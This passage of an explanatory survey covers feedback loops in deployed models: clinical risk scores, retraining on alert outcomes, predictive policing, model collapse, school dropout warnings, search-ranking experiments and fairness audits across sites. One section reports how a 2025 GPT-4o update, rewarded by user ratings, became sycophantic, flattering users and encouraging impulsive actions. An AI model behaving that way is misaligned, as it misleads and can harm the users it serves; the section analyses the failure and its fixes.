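| Give a drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack | 50 heart attacks | 30 heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the beneficial one.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is survival and treatment never reduces it, the policy can only help the group with the better forecast or withdraw treatment from the other group. Either change preserves or widens the survival gap between the groups, so the AUC cannot fall. This holds whatever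 the AUC was before deployment, so external validation offers no protection.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other. They cite the Manchester score, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with small-cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook. The theorem covers this kind of use, but that does not show that the score has harmed anyone.

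Calibration gives a better warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference, so a useful model must lose its calibration. The direction of the error shows whether patients did better or worse than expected, but other changes at the hospital could cause the same error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected care providers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other providers' patients.

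### Retraining on the outcomes of alerts

The usual remedy for lost calibration is to retrain on recent records, which brings the effects of the alerts into the training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two opposite cases. A prediction that a patient will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Retraining on these outcomes leads the model to rate patients like the first as low risk, much as the pneumonia records did for patients with asthma, and to keep predicting death for patients like the second, whom treatment might have saved.

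*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the first case using intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The team divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. Each time the model correctly predicted a death, staff had a 5% chance of preventing it, and if they did, the simulation changed the record to survival. The team then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

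After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so false alarms would rise from 56 to 73 per 100 patients who survived. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

Another assumption may explain part of this drop, which is large for so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe died because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have died without the model. At the original specificity, alerts would save four or five of them, and neglect would kill about four others. Those four had looked safe, so the hospital would have to lower its threshold to catch them, which would cause many false alarms. Such neglect is possible, but the 1% figure was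 not measured.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a second model to predict death. When staff in the simulation prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, the number of deaths in the second model's training data fell from 1,074 to 889. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

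The team tried recording which patients had received care because of a prediction, and separately tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither remedy fully restored the specificity in the retraining experiment. The second also has the drawback of removing many of the highest-risk patients from the data.

The model's mistakes can enter the data too. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the outcomes in future data. According to *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, retraining on such data can amplify errors and increase false positives. For example, suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 healthy patients and doctors accept 30 of these alerts as diagnoses. The next model trains on 30 healthy patients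 labelled as sick and is likely to flag more patients like them. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, prevented deaths made the retrained models underestimate risk. The direction of the error depends on whether a hospital's alerts mostly prevent the outcome or mostly produce a diagnosis.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A model used in a hospital can change what happens to patients. A policing model can distort its own data even without changing how much crime occurs, because police record more crime in the places it sends them.

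Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records from 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey and a simulated population of the city to estimate that drug use was spread much more evenly. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells policing software, on the police records. It would have sent police back to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime.

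That first run contained no feedback, so it shows only that the algorithm reproduces a bias in its data. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, one of the two researchers answers the objection that people do not always use drugs where they live. The comparison between arrests and drug use does assume that people use drugs where they live, though about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. The feedback result does not need this assumption, but it does assume that extra patrols find extra crime.

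Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the neighbourhood. Every day, a police officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

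If two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each is random. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The officer never learns that the crime rates are equal, because early luck determines where later evidence comes from.

If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 11% of visits to neighbourhood B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%. It would be 52% if patrols were allocated in proportion to crime. A visit to B produces slightly more records on average than a visit to A, and those records lead to more visits to B, which produce still more records.

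The theorem does not give a timescale, and with rates this close the process is extremely slow. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Ignoring chance, the balls then grow according to:

B balls/10 = (A balls/10)^1.1

When A has 1,000 balls, B gets about 61% of the patrols. B's share reaches 90% only when A has about 35 billion balls. B's share grows faster when the difference in crime rates is larger or when old records are discarded. PredPol's algorithm discards old records by training on a limited period.

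Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime no matter where the police are patrolling. If these reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as crimes that officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. But Lum and Isaac note that reporting also depends on how much a community trusts the police. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations of PredPol's algorithm, feedback remained a problem even with many reports from residents.

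Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. At the rates above, they find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Because A receives 90% of the visits, the system randomly discards 90% of A's records and keeps 9 on average. It discards 10% of B's records and keeps 9.9 on average. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio, 10 to 11.

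They tested this on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected urn settled near that share. The correction also worked on PredPol's algorithm, although individual runs varied widely.

The correction removes only the effect of how often police visit. If officers record the same behaviour as a crime in one neighbourhood and ignore it in another, the corrected system will still predict more crime in the first. The urn model also assumes that patrols do not prevent crime. Perdomo and colleagues note that they may. If so, recorded crime could fall where patrols increase, and the feedback loop could weaken or reverse.

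### Generative models trained on their own output

Language models and image generators can also change their own data, because people publish the models' output online and developers collect it to train later models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeating this process can cause *model collapse*, in which models first lose rare kinds of content and eventually produce output with little resemblance to the original data. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

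Rare content disappears because a finite sample can miss it. If 1% of texts concern a rare disease, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on that sample will have no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither will its successors.

Ordinary estimation errors also build up. Suppose each generation estimates an average from 100 examples, with a typical error of 1, and then produces the next generation's 100 examples from that estimate. Each generation adds a new error to the old ones, so after 100 generations the typical error is √100 = 10.

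Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this result depends on throwing away the old data. If each generation instead trains on the original data and all the output since, the new examples are a shrinking part of the total. In the example, the error that the k-th generation adds is divided by k, and the typical error after any number of generations is below:

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = √(π²/6) ≈ 1.28

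For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit on the squared error with the same factor of π²/6. In their experiments with language models, image generators and models of molecules, replacing the data worsened performance with each generation, while accumulating data prevented the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

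The two results are consistent, and the second is closer to practice because old text remains when a new model appears. However, accumulation makes the training set larger with every generation. A developer who can train on only a fixed amount of data would have to sample from it, and the share of real data in the sample would shrink. Both sets of experiments fed the models' output back without human selection. In practice, people discard or edit some output before publishing it, and developers filter what they collect. Such selection could preserve quality, but it could also remove unusual content found in the original data.

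### Where the response rules come from

In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no work that has built a distribution map from real deployments. Building one would require deploying many models and recording what followed, which could be expensive or unethical, and the map would still cover only the models tried. Researchers usually invent a formula instead, or take a real dataset and add an assumed response.

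The basic framework is also unrealistic in some respects. It allows people to respond to a model's exact settings, but most people see only its predictions. It also describes the data after people have finished adapting. Drivers may adapt to a new navigation system within hours, while borrowers could take years to adapt to a new lending model.

Some conclusions depend more on these choices than others. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem requires only a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model, not a particular formula for the response, though a developer must measure the response to check that limit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem holds for treatment effects of any size, and clinical trials can show which patients a treatment helps. In contrast, the fall in AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 depends on the assumed rates of prevention and neglect, and the growing concentration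 of patrols in Oakland depends on how much extra crime police find.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examined when developers can learn the response from their own records. In their simplest model, the outcome is a function of the person's features plus α times the prediction. If a developer trains a new model on data collected under one deployed model and then tests it under another, its squared error increases by:

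α² × average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions

In the video example, α is 0.5. If the site's new forecasts differ from the old ones by 4, the squared error increases by 4, even if the original model was perfect for the old data.

To predict this increase, the site needs to know α, but it may not be able to estimate α from ordinary records. If the forecast depends only on a video's features, videos with the same features always have the same forecast. The site therefore cannot tell whether viewers came because of the features themselves or because the forecast led the site to promote the video.

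Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a site can use its records to separate the effect of a prediction from the direct effect of the features. In the first, the predictions contain some randomness, so similar videos receive different forecasts. In the second, the deployed model is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome. In the third, predictions fall into separate categories, such as "promote" and "do not promote", while the direct effect of the features is gradual. Two nearly identical videos can then fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a sudden difference in their views reveals the effect of the promotion. All three require the site to store each prediction alongside the outcome.

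## Field evidence of feedback in live systems

Researchers have assumed the strength of feedback far more often than they have measured it in a live system. In a complete feedback loop, a prediction changes what people do, and the resulting data change the next model. Studies of school dropout in Wisconsin and of clicks on Google have measured the first effect. A ChatGPT update in April 2025 involved both effects, but OpenAI's account does not quantify either.

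### Separating feedback from outside change

Suppose a hospital starts using a model that predicts which patients will soon return, and staff give extra follow-up care to those at high risk. The share of patients who return falls from 20% to 16%. That change has two parts:

observed change = (rate now − rate now without the model) + (rate now without the model − rate before)

The drop in the rate combines the effect of the predictions with the effect of everything else that changed, such as a milder flu season. The hospital can't observe what the rate would be now without the model, so it can't separate the two effects. The predictions might have caused the whole drop or none of it, or they might even have raised the rate while a mild winter lowered it by more.

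The inputs alone also cannot establish whether the model caused a change. Fybish and Susnjak give an ageing population as an example of an outside change, and a triage system that alters patients' arrival patterns as an example of a change the model causes. Both can appear in the records as a different mix of patients.

To estimate what the rate would have been without the predictions, the hospital can withhold them from half its wards, chosen at random. Suppose the rate falls to 17% in those wards and 16% in the others. All the wards had the same winter, so the hospital can attribute about 1 point of the drop to 16% to the predictions and 3 points to other causes, apart from chance differences between the wards.

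The hospital can also calculate scores for patients in the control wards without showing the scores to staff. If the model has become less accurate in every ward, something other than the staff's response to the scores has probably changed. If it has become less accurate only where staff see the scores, they are probably preventing the outcomes it predicts.

The comparison fails if the predictions also affect the control group. Nurses who work on both kinds of ward might take time from control patients to follow up patients with high scores. The gap between the groups would then overstate the benefit. Randomising whole hospitals reduces this problem but requires many hospitals.

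### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

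OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This creates a feedback loop, because the model's answers influence the ratings, which influence the next model. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the loop can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

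Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of messages, and the results generally looked good. It also ran *A/B tests*, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

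The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic.

An A/B test has a control group, so it can separate the effect of an update from outside changes. But it measures only the outcomes the developer chooses. OpenAI's tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, both the training signal and the test will favour flattery. In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

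On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The update clearly caused the problem, since no outside event could have changed the model's behaviour so quickly. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because the same update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Measuring the ratings' contribution would require training otherwise identical versions with and without them.

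OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline test, the average score was 64% lower for GPT-5's main model (0.052) than for GPT-4o (0.145). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

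The offline test therefore predicted the improvement after deployment fairly well. However, OpenAI trained the model to lower a sycophancy score. If the tests scored answers the same way training did, they could miss forms of sycophancy that the score does not measure.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model. It reported that after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations.

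### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since tried to forecast how often a model will misbehave before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how many of the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these forecasts with how often each kind occurred after release.

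This method assumes that people will have the same conversations with the new model as with the old one, but feedback could make that false. After releasing GPT-5.4, the team tested the assumption by having it answer conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and others they had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the testing software were the same both times, so any difference in misbehaviour came from the conversations.

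The differences were modest compared with the largest forecasting errors. For one kind of misbehaviour, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from mismatches between the testing software and the live product, such as in how the model's tools behaved. The team estimates that without these mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

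Even that factor measures feedback imperfectly. The two sets of conversations came from different periods, so they could differ because users had adapted to GPT-5.4 or because people were asking about different things. The method also regenerates only one answer at a time, so it may miss changes that build up as a user and a model respond to each other.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the system used more than 40 facts about a pupil, the school and the district to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders needed attention first.

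If a high-risk label brings a pupil help, that pupil becomes more likely to graduate, so a useful warning should make its own prediction less likely to come true. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happened, using records of about 215,000 pupils.

The predictions ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores were consistently lower than pupils' actual chances of graduating, and the gap was larger for White pupils than for others. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White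 pupils at equal risk.

To estimate the effect of the labels, the team used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A pupil at 0.784 and one at 0.786 are nearly identical, but only the first is labelled high risk. The quantity of interest is:

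effect = average of (graduation if labelled high risk − graduation if labelled moderate risk), for pupils at the cut-off

Pupils on both sides of the cut-off lived through the same years, so outside changes that affected them equally can't explain a difference between them. The comparison covered 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, all from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6. Being labelled moderate risk instead of low risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.1.

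The system labelled about 11% of pupils as high risk, or roughly 7,000 of the 65,000 in each grade. If the effect were 4.8 points for all of them, about 340 more pupils would graduate on time each year. But the data are also consistent with no effect. A study would need about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a 4.8-point effect.

The design also has a weakness that a larger sample would not remove. A counsellor with limited time might help a high-risk pupil instead of a moderate-risk one. The gap at the cut-off would then partly reflect help that moderate-risk pupils had lost, and the system would have produced fewer extra graduates than the gap suggests. A trial that left whole schools without predictions would avoid this problem.

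Two such trials have tested similar systems. In one, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year chronic absence was slightly lower in the assigned schools, but the system had no effect on other measured outcomes, such as suspensions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

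### Why good predictions may have changed little

A prediction helps a pupil only if someone acts on it effectively. Wisconsin advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state did not prescribe what to do for them. The state also kept no systematic record of what schools did. So if the true effect is small, researchers cannot tell whether schools did little or tried things that did not work.

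The predictions may also have added little to what schools could have learned more simply. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils whom each model rated as most at risk, the graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the school-level model.

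The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but both groups contained many pupils who needed help. If a programme raises any such pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups, which the study did not test with an actual programme.

School-level predictions work well in Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts also offer a more practical way to improve graduation rates. Schools can respond with measures that can't be targeted at one pupil, such as smaller classes or better facilities. But struggling pupils in successful schools are easier to overlook. Perdomo and colleagues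 warn that the finding may not apply in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### How far search rankings steer clicks

A search engine can influence people directly, without a counsellor or doctor acting on its predictions. Its ranking predicts which results users will want, and users see that ranking before they choose. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how strongly the order of results affects clicks.

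They used a measure called *performative power*, which Hardt and colleagues had proposed in 2022. It is the largest average change that a platform could cause in people's outcomes by changing its algorithm:

performative power = maximum over a in A of (1/|Q|) × Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here A is the set of alternative algorithms, Q is the set of people or searches, and |Q| is the size of Q. The sum runs over every q in Q, and E is the expected value. The outcome for q is z₀(q) under the current algorithm and zₐ(q) under alternative a. In the search experiment, the outcome was 1 if the user clicked the result that Google had ranked first and 0 otherwise.

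Nobody can observe the same search under two rankings, so z₀(q) and zₐ(q) are never both known. The difference between the average click rates is still a lower bound on performative power, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the averages but not in the formula.

The team wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly showed either the original page or one of several altered versions, such as one with the first two results swapped. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too quick for users to notice. Repeating a search gave the same version, so users could not discover the alternatives by reloading the page. The extension recorded the positions of clicks but not the search terms.

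Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's top-ranked result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over these clicks was therefore at least 0.27.

Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. On pages that normally included a shopping box, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and the advertisements and boxes were added.

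In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A company that judged its search ranking only by clicks would therefore find support for whichever of these arrangements it used. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of them are close to performatively stable, at least compared with other fixed reorderings. This field evidence supports the comparison of stable models to echo chambers. Google's top result still attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, so Google's order did contain real information.

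The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users. However, the European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom when it investigated whether Google had demoted rival shopping services and promoted its own. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

The experiment also measured only immediate responses to small changes. If Google permanently ranked worse results first, users might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine. The experiment did not feed the altered clicks back into Google's algorithm, so it does not show how the ranking would change after retraining.

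To apply these results to a business, an investigator must also know how much of its traffic comes from search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two results. If Google could divert about 53% of those clicks, it would control about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

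### Measured and assumed responses

The field results can be roughly compared with the assumptions in the simulations. About 17% of Wisconsin's moderate-risk pupils did not graduate on time. If the rate was the same for pupils at the cut-off, an effect of 4.8 points means the high-risk label prevented about 28% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred.

| Response | Basis | Size |
|---|---|---|
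| Deaths prevented after a correct alert | Assumed by Vaid and colleagues | 5% |
| Kidney injuries prevented after a correct alert | Assumed by Vaid and colleagues | 50% |
| Extra crime recorded where police are sent | Assumed by Lum and Isaac | 20% |
| Failures to graduate prevented by a high-risk label | Estimated in Wisconsin | 28% (−12% to 68%) |
| Extra clicks when the top result is first, not second | Measured on Google | 79% |

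The search effect is about four times the 20% response that Lum and Isaac assumed for police records, which shows that a much stronger response can occur in a live system. This does not mean that 20% is too low for police records, because clicking a link and recording a crime are very different actions. The Wisconsin estimate is too imprecise to rule out either of the prevention rates that Vaid and colleagues assumed.

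Feedback may affect a model's accuracy less in live systems than in simulations. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, the AUC fell by 0.08 after one retraining. In Wisconsin, the AUC was 0.80, whereas an early study of the system had estimated 0.86. Feedback could explain some of this difference, because successful help for high-risk pupils would lower the AUC. But in a rough calculation with the three risk labels, removing a benefit of 4.8 points from every high-risk pupil raises the AUC by only about 0.02. The other 0.04 would need another explanation, such as a change in the pupils or an early estimate that was too optimistic.

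Simulations also tend to retrain the model as soon as people have responded, but in live systems the delay varies widely. Wisconsin had to wait about five years to learn whether an eighth-grader had graduated on time. Its model for the 2020–21 school year was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so any effect of a warning took at least five years to reach a later model. ChatGPT's users rate answers within seconds, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

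## Fairness results that change after deployment

Wisconsin's dropout scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, more so for White pupils than for others. A *fairness audit* compares a model's results between groups of people to find gaps like this. An audit describes one population at one time, so its result can stop being true when the model moves to a new place or when its decisions change the people it is used on.

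### Three definitions of fairness

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, discuss three common definitions for models that make yes-or-no predictions:

- *Demographic parity*: the share of people with a positive prediction is the same in every group.
- *Equal opportunity*: sensitivity is the same in every group, so people who have the condition are equally likely to get a positive prediction.
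- *Equalised odds*: sensitivity is the same in every group, and so is the false positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the model flags.

Suppose a model detects a disease with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in two groups, and 20% of each group has the disease. The model meets all three definitions, and its positive predictive value is 67% in both groups. A clinic then uses it in a region where only 5% of the second group has the disease.

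| In the new region | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged by the model | 24% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |

The model still meets equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it no longer meets demographic parity. That may not matter, since a group with less disease should have fewer positive predictions. The change in predictive value is more serious. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, 70% of the patients they treat in the second group will be healthy, compared with 33% in the first.

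Adjusting the model cannot remove this conflict. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and a share p of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

If s and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the groups' predictive values must also differ, unless the model has no false positives or detects nobody. Equalised odds compares only s and f, so an audit that checks nothing else would pass the model in both regions.

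### Why fairness failed to transfer between clinics

The model in this example kept equalised odds because the disease looked the same in both regions. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give the general conditions, where A is the group a person belongs to:

equalised odds carries over if P(X | Y, A) stays the same

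demographic parity carries over if P(X | A) stays the same

Both conditions allow group sizes to change. Taturyan and colleagues used this to redefine fairness as stability under such changes. If a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of another, the share it flags overall falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. Under demographic parity, the overall share stays constant. They developed a training method whose fairness guarantee holds for any mix of groups, and tested it on standard benchmarks. For demographic parity, the guarantee holds only if nothing changes within each group, so it would not cover the disease example.

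Schrouff and colleagues examined two medical models for which more had changed than the mix of groups. One identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained ten copies of it on 12,024 cases from a US service and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. On US test cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

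To find out what had changed, the team compared the two datasets one variable at a time, adjusting for whatever influences that variable. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44 instead of 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, the rates of 3 of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly. The images also differed between patients with the same condition, age and sex. The paper calls a change in several parts of the data at once a *compound shift*.

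Neither condition for transfer held, so there was no reason to expect the US result to carry over. However, the tests do not show which of the changes caused the age gap. They can also miss differences in small samples, and they cover only what the clinics recorded.

The other model predicts whether an intensive care patient will stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on records from the general units of one Boston hospital and tested it on the hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both settings, but predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were worse than for other ages in the general units and better in the cardiac units.

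The team then adjusted the predictions to meet equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but it rose to 11.4 when the model was used in the cardiac units of the same hospital. One possible reason is that the correction helped patients aged 45 to 64, who were behind in the general units but already ahead in the cardiac units.

Some methods are meant to keep a model fair in new settings by using only inputs whose relationships stay stable. Schrouff and colleagues note that the best-known of these methods does not work when label rates change for reasons the inputs do not capture. Applied to the intensive care model, it would have left no inputs to use.

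### Fairness corrections tested at other hospitals

Estimating how common such failures are takes more than two models. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They built each model to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any abnormality. They used ordinary training and five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce differences between groups. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the rate of errors that could leave a sick patient untreated, and grouped patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined.

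With ordinary training, the gaps between the youngest and oldest adults were as large as 30 percentage points. Alternative training methods often worked well on other Boston images. For example, models trained the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other, and group DRO and DANN could close this gap with little change in AUC. DANN trains a network so that a second network cannot predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features.

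The team then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic that the team examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so the results of a fairness audit can sometimes hold at other sites.

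A gap in error rates can appear when a distribution shift harms a model's performance more for one group than another. One model, trained in California to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also asked how a hospital should choose a model if it has data only from its own patients. They compared methods over 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic. On average, choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps in the new datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data.

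The evidence for this advice is weaker than the published p-values suggest. They are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 results could not produce. The test appears to have treated 1,000 resamples of those results as independent evidence. The advice also has medical exceptions. For example, a breast cancer model should not ignore sex, because sex affects the risk of the disease.

Correcting one fairness measure also made others worse. Among models that recognised X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85). Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equal error rates can lower performance for every group.

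### A lending rule that lowers credit scores

In these medical studies, the population changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Research on *long-term fairness* examines cases where the model's decisions change the population. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and warns that standard fairness methods may not achieve fairness over time.

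Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gave an influential example. A bank lends to people whose credit scores are above a threshold, which can differ between groups. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. With a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, a borrower who repays with probability p can expect this change:

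expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

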